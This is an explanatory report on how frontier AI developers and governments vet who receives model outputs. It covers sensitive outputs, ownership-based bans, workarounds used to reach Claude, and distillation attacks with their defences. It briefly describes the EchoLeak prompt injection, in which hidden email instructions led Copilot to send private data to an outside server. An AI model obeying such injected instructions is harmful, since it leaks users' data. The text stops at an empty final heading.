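# Vetting the companies, AI models and foreign agencies that may receive a frontier AI system's outputs

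## What leaves a frontier AI system, who may receive it and what vetting checks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the larger models in OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude series. A person or program sends it a request, and it returns an output, such as an explanation, working code or a report on a software weakness. Most outputs could go to anybody, but some could help an attacker break into a company's network or help a rival train a competing model, so developers and governments have begun to vet recipients. Vetting means checking a would-be recipient against set criteria before giving access, and repeating the check for as long as the access lasts.

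Vetting the recipients of frontier AI outputs is a recent practice. In April 2025, analysts who spoke to IT Brew (2025) regarded OpenAI's new identity check on organisations as a first step. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

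### What can be sensitive in an output

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, and it is most dangerous before users have installed a fix, or patch. *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (Help Net Security) describes one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's Mythos model found the flaw and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates used to verify a website's identity, and so run a fake site for a bank. That flaw now has a patch, but by 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of them, about one in eight. Some of the rest may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. A list of the unpatched flaws would still help attackers, so Anthropic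 withheld the details of nearly all its early finds.

Other outputs contain technical knowledge that export law controls, such as code for a missile guidance system. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states, defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that basic research and public information are generally exempt. Law Reform Institute researchers tested whether publicly available models from four US developers would supply such knowledge, and reported the results in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Working with an expert in the US rules on defence exports, they asked plain questions and did not try to get past the models' safeguards. Every model returned information that would probably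 count as controlled in at least one category of defence article. The researchers built nothing from the answers, so they cannot say whether a missile engineer could have relied on them. The test was a proof of concept and did not measure how often models return such information.

A model's answer can also contain a customer's confidential data, because businesses connect models to their email and files. In early 2025 the security firm Aim Security Labs found a flaw, "EchoLeak", that could expose such data in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, explains how it worked. An outsider sent an email with hidden instructions, Copilot processed them along with the rest of the mail, and its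 response sent an outside server private data that would have been harmless in an answer to its owner.

Finally, a rival can use a system's answers for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the system's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A filter that inspects answers one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each request looks like office work. But tens of thousands of variations on the prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, yield a training set.

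### Who receives outputs

The simplest recipient is a direct customer, who uses the developer's own chat service or its API (application programming interface, which lets programs query the model). Cloud companies also resell access. Microsoft, for instance, offers OpenAI's models through Azure and lets its own customers set permissions, so OpenAI may know a good deal about Microsoft but little about the person using the model. Companies that build products on a model are another intermediary. Someone who uses a legal-research tool may have no account with the developer of the underlying model, and may not know which company that is.

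Suppliers receive outputs as part of their work. Anthropic passes suspected vulnerabilities to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw and write it up for the maintainers, so these firms hold details of many unpatched flaws. Outsiders can also use a supplier's access to reach the system itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post and therefore a weak source, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began.

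The recipient can be another AI model. Developers can have one model grade another's answers and use the grades to train the model being graded, and Anthropic says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude as the grader.

Outside testers examine models for dangers that the developer may have overlooked. METR measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Such testers deliberately elicit information that vetting should keep from getting out. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a test for help with chemical or biological weapons could release controlled information to whoever runs it. The developer's own staff could also receive such information, because they may work with unreleased models that lack the public version's safeguards.

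Government agencies test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 of them between 2023 and 2025, often before release. But even a friendly government isn't guaranteed early access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them.

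### Outputs, hosted access and weights

*Position Paper: Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) separates a developer's decision about which aspects of a model to make available from its decision about who receives them. The least a developer can share is an output, such as a vulnerability report. The recipient can copy or forward the report, and the developer cannot take it back, but the recipient cannot use it to get more outputs from the model.

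A customer of a hosted service can request as many outputs as the account allows. The model runs on the provider's servers, which receive everything the customer sends, so the provider can tie requests to a name, log them and close the account. For these reasons, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, recommends hosted interfaces or structured agreements for the most capable systems.

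A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it or study it to build a competitor. The developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, but weights can also spread without the developer intending it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Any checks Meta had made on the researchers did not cover the people who downloaded the model there.

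Testers often need an intermediate level of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) describes three levels. Black-box access lets a tester query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, or permission to train it further on the tester's own data. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. Each step allows more rigorous testing but makes a leak more damaging.

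Hurel and colleagues class distillation as a form of model theft, because a rival that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train at least a partial working copy without access to the original model's weights. Securing the weights is therefore not enough to protect the model's abilities.

### What vetting checks

A developer or a government can put seven questions about a would-be recipient. None of them has evidence that settles it.

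| Criterion | Question | Usual evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who controls the organisation? | Company registers, lists of shareholders | Owners behind a nominee; control through loans or contracts |
| Location | Where is the user? | Internet address, billing address | Connections and resellers that disguise the country |
| Nationality | Which citizenship or residence status does the user hold? | Passport, residence permit | Colleagues of other nationalities on the same account |
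| Identity | Is the user who they claim to be? | Photo ID, proof of employment | Forged or borrowed papers; a real person's intentions |
| Purpose | What will the user do with the outputs? | Written application, professional record | A false statement, or a later change of plan |
| Security practice | Can the recipient protect what it receives? | Audits, certificates, questionnaires | Lapses after the audit; weak suppliers outside its scope |
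| Conduct | What does the user in fact do? | Request logs, payment records | Activity spread over many accounts; use of outputs elsewhere |

A customer can pass a check on location but fail one on ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from China and other excluded countries were reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which would pass a location check. Anthropic responded by barring companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but this one would permit a customer whose 49% shareholder, from an excluded country, has a decisive voice on the board.

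A consultant quoted by IT Brew likened OpenAI's identity checks to the "know your customer" rules that financial firms follow to prevent money laundering. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to show government photo ID from a permitted country and prove their link to an organisation. It also expected OpenAI to use the names to trace harmful exchanges that had slipped past its safeguards. If so, much of the value of an ID check lies in identifying who was responsible after misuse.

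Nationality is even harder to check. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when the Commerce Department's order arrived in June 2026, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models. Better paperwork would have helped only partly. Mayur Upadhyaya, the head of the software company APIContext, told SC Media UK that development teams, suppliers and customers are "inherently international", and one company account may serve people of several nationalities. Just Security adds that users can misstate both their nationality and their location, and that the people a rule would exclude have a strong reason to do so.

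Conduct is the only vetting criterion that does not depend on what the recipient chooses to disclose. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns through IP addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. But a developer can collect this evidence only after it has sent some outputs, and proxy resellers hid the campaigns by mixing the campaigns' requests with those of unrelated customers. The developer must also host the model itself, because it has no logs of a model that somebody else runs.

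Vetting criteria should depend on the output at risk. Conduct matters most for distillation, where each request looks innocent. For unpatched vulnerabilities, purpose and security practices matter more, because an honest researcher with a poorly secured laptop can do as much damage as a dishonest researcher. Nationality and location matter for controlled technology largely because export law takes them into account.

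### Data going the other way

The discussion so far has covered sensitive material that passes from a frontier model to outsiders. In public debate, people often confuse this with a second flow, in which an institution sends its own sensitive data to an outside AI service and has to vet the vendor. A hospital that asks a hosted model to summarise patient records is part of both flows. The developer may want to know that the hospital is genuine, while the hospital needs to know where the records go, who can read them and which government could demand them.

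The vendor's own suppliers and connections also matter. In August 2025 Google's security researchers reported that thieves had stolen access tokens, which work much like passwords, from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. Hurel and colleagues recount that the thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of that data, which didn't require asking a frontier model for anything dangerous.

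A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all control over who receives which outputs. Downloading those weights can still be the cautious choice for an institution worried about its own data, because a model that runs on the institution's machines need not send anything to the developer. A government can therefore sensibly bar a foreign company's hosted service and still permit its downloadable model.

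### Who sets the criteria

No common standard determines which of these checks a developer must make. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a RUSI commentary that gives her own view and not the institute's, Louise Marie Hurel calls access standards "fragmented" and writes that the laboratories set them "in an ad hoc fashion" for different groups. Her earlier paper with Glantz and Cuthbert, which drew on 39 experts and had Google's support, found much the same for outside testers: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give them "appropriate access" but does not define it. Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving some people more access than others. Her complaint is about who decides, whether they publish their criteria and what an excluded applicant can do about it.

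Since June 2026, the laboratories have no longer decided alone who may use their models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Government involvement has not so far made the criteria more transparent. Hurel contrasts the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when officials may demand access to a model, with the US executive order of June 2026, which uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government may preview before release.

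## Anthropic's ban on companies controlled from China and other excluded countries

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic stopped offering Claude to companies controlled from China or from other places where it does not offer its products, wherever those companies operate. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* described the policy as the first of its kind from a major US AI company. The rule relies on who owns a customer, which Anthropic can at least in principle find out, whereas it cannot know in advance whether a foreign government will put pressure on that customer.

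### What Anthropic barred and why

Anthropic wrote the rule because companies could use subsidiaries abroad to get around its older ban, which was based on location. The new rule excludes organisations whose ownership structures "subject them to control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted". This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. The general test is control, and majority ownership is the only form of control that Anthropic specifies.

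Anthropic's main argument is that companies controlled by an authoritarian state may be legally required to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad cannot easily refuse. Such a company could use Claude to build applications that end up serving a foreign military. It could also use Claude's answers for distillation, speeding up its own AI development. Anthropic adds a commercial concern, that these companies would compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, of which Anthropic is one. The announcement gives no example of a subsidiary that had done any of these things, so the military argument in particular rests on what a state could demand. The rule also fits the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had already publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg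 Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

Anthropic enforces the ownership rule through its contracts, so a company that breaks it risks losing access to Claude but does not commit an offence just by breaking it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers must comply with its policy on supported regions and answer reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. They may not resell access without approval, and Anthropic can suspend them if it reasonably believes they have broken these terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also applies the regional policy to individuals and forbids them from sharing their accounts.

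### A worked example of indirect ownership

Suppose a company in Beijing owns 80% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Does the Beijing company indirectly own more than half of the software firm?

One way to answer is to multiply the stakes. Since 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, the Beijing company has a 48% economic interest in the Singapore firm. If the firm paid out $100 in dividends and the holding company passed on its share, $48 would reach the Beijing company. By this method, the firm is just under the threshold and may use Claude.

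The other way is to follow majority control down the chain. If votes are proportional to shares, the Beijing company's 80% lets it choose the holding company's directors. Those directors cast 60% of the votes in the Singapore firm, so the other shareholders cannot outvote the Beijing company at either level. This method attributes the whole 60% to the Beijing company, and Anthropic's rule bars the Singapore firm.

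Anthropic does not define "indirectly" or give a formula, so the 50% test alone does not settle whether the Singapore firm is barred. But the first part of the rule bars firms whose ownership structure subjects them to control from China, and this firm's plainly does. The 50% figure follows the word "includes", which makes it an example of control rather than a limit. Anthropic's commercial terms state that "including" is not a limiting word. That clause does not govern the announcement, but it suggests how Anthropic's lawyers use the term. The rule is therefore better read as barring the firm. If the holding company had its headquarters in Shanghai, its direct 60% stake would be enough to bar the firm.

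US sanctions also apply through chains of ownership. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and organisations it names, called blocked persons, and of entities in which they own 50% or more. In an OFAC example, a blocked person owns 50% of Entity A, which owns 50% of Entity B. Multiplying the stakes gives only 25%, but Entity B is also blocked because OFAC counts all of Entity A's holdings once a blocked person owns half of Entity A.

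Following the chain is sometimes the more lenient method. Suppose instead that the Beijing company owns 30% of the Singapore firm directly, plus 45% of a holding company that owns the other 70%. Multiplying gives 30% + (0.45 × 70%) = 61.5%. Following the chain gives only 30%, because the holding company's 70% doesn't count unless the Beijing company owns at least half of the holding company. Anthropic could justify a ban here by multiplying, but whether the Beijing company controls the Singapore firm would depend on who holds the other 55% of the holding company and whether they vote together.

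### The US government's 50% rules

The Commerce Department adopted a similar test 25 days after Anthropic did. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. A legally separate subsidiary used to escape the restrictions unless BIS listed it by name. BIS worried, much as Anthropic did, that listed organisations would set up new companies abroad. Its Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), extends the restrictions to any foreign entity at least half owned by listed organisations.

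BIS also adds separate owners' stakes together. In its example, two listed companies hold 35% and 15% of Company C. Their combined 50% meets the threshold, so the rule covers Company C. It also covers Company D, because Company C owns 50% of it.

| | Anthropic's rule | Treasury's 50% rule | BIS Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners that count | Companies with headquarters in excluded regions | Blocked persons | Entities on two BIS lists and some blocked persons |
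| Threshold | More than 50%, or control by other means | 50% or more | 50% or more |
| Several owners | Not stated | Added together | Added together |
| Customers in the US | Barred | Can be blocked | Outside the rule |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The small difference in the threshold affects joint ventures. A company owned equally by a Chinese and a European partner falls outside Anthropic's majority test, so to exclude it Anthropic would have to show that the Chinese partner controls it. If the Chinese partner were on the Entity List, the BIS rule would cover the same company automatically. A much larger difference is that both government rules start from lists of named parties, while Anthropic excludes the subsidiaries of every company based in China, including companies that no government has accused of anything.

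The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025 with the notice *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). A year later BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS gave no substantive reason, but the firm connects the extension with a trade truce in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* concludes that the rule's eventual return may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy. Anthropic's rule, a term in a private contract, stayed in force throughout.

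Even an active Affiliates Rule might not stop a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore from using Claude. US export controls have a gap when a foreign user accesses technology through the cloud and nothing is shipped. A bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, had not passed as of June 2026, though its sponsor said he had been working on it for years (Fortune, 2026). Apart from special measures such as that month's order on two of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's own terms were the main obstacle to such a firm using Claude.

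### How staff of Chinese companies reached Claude anyway

The Financial Times reported on 2 July 2026 that employees of large Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant Financial, the Chinese payments company, had given staff corporate Claude accounts. Staff reached them through the company's intranet, which was connected to its Singapore entity, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Anthropic had meant to close this loophole ten months earlier. Ant is one of China's best-known companies, so a check on the Singapore entity's parent would probably have exposed the connection.

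ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not itself provide access to Claude, but five of its employees told the newspaper that it had begun to reimburse engineers for personal subscriptions. The engineers used these through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. An ownership test is of little use here because the account holder is a person, not a company, and Anthropic never sees the expense claim that links the engineer to ByteDance.

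According to the same report, as relayed by the Russian news site The Insider, companies registered in Singapore were also buying access to Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and letting staff in mainland China use it over internal networks. Anthropic's ban covers customers who come through a cloud service, as The Decoder noted when the rule appeared. But for these customers, Anthropic depends at least partly on Microsoft to ask about their owners and pass on the answers.

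These practices broke Anthropic's terms but, according to the newspaper's sources, not US or Chinese law. Anthropic replied that it was the only major AI developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, and that it kept updating its systems for finding violators. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), from Investing.com, describes the company as tightening its efforts. The reports do not give the number of accounts Anthropic closed.

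Users discovered hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag people who were in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. One of the signals was the time zone of the user's device, according to The Insider. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called the code an experiment from March to stop account abuse. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of copying Claude's abilities, reportedly told its employees to stop using the tool. A time zone indicates location, not ownership, so it would not distinguish a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore from other firms there. Singapore also keeps the same time as Beijing.

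Some users in China appear to get access to Claude through brokers rather than through an employer or a cloud company. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that brokers were reselling account tokens, the codes that give a program access to a paid account. IANS, an Indian news agency, was relaying someone else's report, so its claim that the market had grown rapidly should be treated with some caution. If the claim is right, Anthropic's measures over the summer did not remove the demand. A broker's account may belong to a real person in a permitted country, with no Chinese owner, and would then pass every ownership check.

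### OpenAI's country list and the sale of Cursor

OpenAI also publishes a list of the countries it supports, which does not include China, but the list may not stop Chinese companies from buying through another seller. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, reported in June 2026 that ByteDance, Ant, Tencent and Meituan were using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure. The evidence is thin, because the outlet's source was Cryptopolitan, a cryptocurrency news site. If the report is accurate, Chinese companies that Anthropic refuses to serve could buy a competing US model from Microsoft instead.

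OpenAI has nevertheless acted on a customer's change of owner for reasons other than the new owner's nationality. In August 2026 it announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX is American, so neither OpenAI's country list nor a rule like Anthropic's would have required this.

A customer can become barred under Anthropic's rule after it opens an account. For example, if a Singapore firm with no Chinese shareholders at signup later sells 51% of its shares to a company in Shenzhen, it is barred from that day, even if its staff, office and requests to Claude stay the same. A developer that checks ownership only at signup will miss the change.

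### Where ownership is a poor guide

A minority shareholder can still control a company, for instance through special voting shares that turn 20% of the equity into a majority of the votes. BIS does not automatically apply its Affiliates Rule in such cases, but it treats a significant minority stake or overlapping boards as a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to investigate further. BIS can also add the company to the Entity List by name. Anthropic's control test is broader as written, since it could bar such a company at once, but it is also vaguer. The announcement does not list the signs of control Anthropic looks for, so a firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder cannot tell in advance whether it may use Claude.

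The majority test also has a gap because it counts only stakes held by companies. If a Chinese entrepreneur personally owns all of a Singapore firm, the test misses the firm because its owner is not a company headquartered in China. If she runs the firm from Beijing, the general wording about control probably covers it. If she has lived in Singapore for ten years, it is much harder to say whether that wording covers the firm, and Anthropic's stated worry about legal pressure may or may not apply to her.

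Hidden owners are a problem for any such rule. Under the BIS rule, an exporter that knows a listed organisation has a stake in a customer, but cannot establish how large it is, must resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence before shipping. Anthropic's announcement contains no equivalent instruction. Thorough checks would also be a large task, since Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers when it announced its ban, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. BIS concedes that tracing owners takes more time than screening names, especially for privately held companies, but says commercial vendors already do this work for firms that must comply with Treasury sanctions. Anthropic could presumably buy the same service, at least for its larger accounts, though it would not help against nominees who hold shares for someone else and lie about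 it.

The rule also shuts out harmless firms. A European maker of accounting software with a Chinese majority owner may have no connection with any military and no interest in training an AI model. Anthropic's answer is that the parent's legal duties make pressure hard to resist wherever the firm operates and whatever its people want, so even a well-intentioned firm might later be forced to cooperate. But this argument supports caution more strongly than it supports a total ban, since what a foreign state could gain from an accounting firm's use of Claude is not obviously worth the effort of compelling the firm.

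BIS let a foreign affiliate request an exclusion, which officials could grant if they found no significant risk that goods would pass to the listed owner. It expected about 30 requests a year under the Entity List. Anthropic has an appeal form for users who believe it wrongly closed their account, which helps a firm that Anthropic has mistaken for a Chinese-owned one. But the announcement gives no way for a firm that admits its ownership to show that it is harmless.

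An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Dawn reported, and acknowledged that some of the business would probably go to competitors. The company still said the step was necessary. It had just raised $13 billion, so it could afford the loss, but a smaller developer might have found the decision harder.

It is less clear whether the ban improved security much. The Decoder doubted in 2025 that it would have much immediate practical effect, because Chinese companies had capable models like Qwen and DeepSeek. The workarounds reported in 2026 count somewhat against that view. ByteDance paid for its engineers' Claude subscriptions even though it develops its own AI models, which suggests that the engineers did not consider domestic models a full replacement. The same reports make it doubtful that the ban kept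 Claude from the companies it targeted.

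## Rival developers that train their models on a frontier model's answers

Anthropic barred companies controlled from China partly to stop rival developers from training their own models on Claude's answers. In February 2026 it announced that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had been doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. It accused them of sending Claude requests and keeping the replies, not of breaking into its servers or copying its weights.

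### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil another company's model first picks an ability to copy, such as finding errors in code, and prepares many prompts that require it. It then sends the prompts to the model and saves the answers.

The most useful output for a rival to save is the model's reasoning, the working that many recent models write out before they answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling these transcripts the most valuable data for this kind of training. A final answer might contain only the corrected code, while the reasoning may show how the model narrowed down the error, which tool it used and where it went wrong at first.

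The developer then trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce the saved text. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the student assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the token the original model wrote becomes more probable. A common measure of the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so raising the probability from 10% to 50% reduces the error from about 2.3 to about 0.7. After training on millions of answers, the student responds to similar tasks much as the original model would.

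The original model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a student model is rewarded for its better attempts at tasks. Distillers can have the original model write the tasks (tens of thousands of them, according to Anthropic) or grade the attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

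### Why an ordinary customer check may not reveal a rival

A developer that trains its model on a frontier model's answers, a practice called distillation, needs vetting even if it never asks about anything dangerous. If it collects enough answers about code, it may end up with a model that finds flaws by itself, whereas an attacker who obtains a vulnerability report learns about only one. The developer can also publish its model's weights. Anthropic argues that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

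Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, shows why this practice worries US officials. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, wrote that a US developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu tried to distil Claude while developing the model, GLM-5.3. If Anthropic is right, careful vetting of Mythos's users would have kept its abilities from rivals for only a few months.

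A check on a customer's name, address and payment card may not reveal a rival, because someone else can open the account. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers used proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Fraudsters most often set up accounts through Anthropic's arrangements for education, security research and start-ups. New companies and individual researchers presumably have little trading history for a developer to check. Asking customers about their purpose doesn't help much either, because a start-up that uses Claude's answers in a product may send much the same requests as one that trains a model on them.

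A rival can also pass answers on to its own customers. The Tribune reports that, according to Anthropic in October, queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had reached Claude, including a request, linked to the Chinese military, to analyze surveillance footage. Anthropic had no opportunity to vet the Moonshot user who received Claude's answer in that case.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It broke down the exchanges by company, but not the accounts.

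| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence linking the traffic to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, interpreting images | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
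| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a request's text. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It described this evidence but did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

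MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three developers, accounts for about 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests it wanted the latest abilities and not just cheap text.

The 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 each. Anthropic did not say how long the accounts were active, but over 60 working days that would be about 11 requests a day, fewer than a busy programmer might send. A limit low enough to catch the average account would therefore also catch many honest customers. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and even 999 accounts would have averaged about 3,400 requests each.

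Patterns across accounts are better evidence of distillation than the volume of requests from any one account. Two customers may happen to ask for the same kind of data analysis, but many unrelated customers are unlikely to send similar prompts on a coordinated schedule, as DeepSeek's accounts allegedly did.

### Other accusations and the replies

OpenAI had made a similar accusation 11 days earlier. In a memo to the House China committee, it wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions and reached models through third parties that hid the source of the requests, according to The News. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in early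 2025.

Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, according to written testimony that Yusuf Mahmood gave to the House China committee in April 2026. He cited a report by Google's threat intelligence group for the claim about Google. All the accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, nor did Zhipu about Anthropic's claims in October. Moonshot made no public reply in the first day after the White House accused it in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). China's government had already rejected similar accusations and credited the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. A commentary from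 Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the US campaign to unease over China's advances, especially its open-source models.

### How developers defend their models

By the time of the February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened identity checks on the types of account that fraudsters had used most and built tools that look for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic now sometimes bans the accounts in a campaign less than two hours after it begins.

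A developer can also make its answers less useful for training by withholding the reasoning or showing only a summary. A customer who asks for a bug fix still gets the corrected code, but a rival does not get the steps that led to it. Anthropic has gone further with its recent models by restricting access to protected reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, only the organisation that made the original request can access it. Two classifiers, models trained to recognise a particular kind of request, also screen for attempts to extract it.

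Some defences change the answer a suspected distiller receives. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as distillation, a weaker model answers it and Anthropic tells the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Anthropic had also given Fable a separate, invisible safeguard for requests about developing frontier models, but apologised for it in a June 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while it could release an invisible one quickly and aim it more narrowly. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff". The same choice arises with distillation, since secretly worsening answers might fool a rival but would also mislead any honest customer flagged by mistake.

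No developer sees all of a rival's traffic, so developers also benefit from telling one another about fraudulent accounts and the networks behind them. They do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and that uncertainty about what the law allows has limited the sharing. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. US agencies issued similar guidance on cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing in 2015.

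### What the defences have achieved and what they cost

The best available figures come from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). On 12 October, the company estimated that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers collected by 90 to 99%, but it described the evidence as early.

KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited this result, and that a drop on Anthropic's platform does not prove that the distillers have given up, since they may be using other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected services.

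Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a company that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 100 blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive for a distiller, but legitimate customers could also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

Another burden on customers is that software on new accounts can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation with the latest models. Some legitimate products do this, for instance to shorten a long exchange, and Anthropic warns that their makers may need to adjust them. Anthropic also says it gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. A developer that depends more on each sale might accept more suspicious traffic.

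### The US government's response

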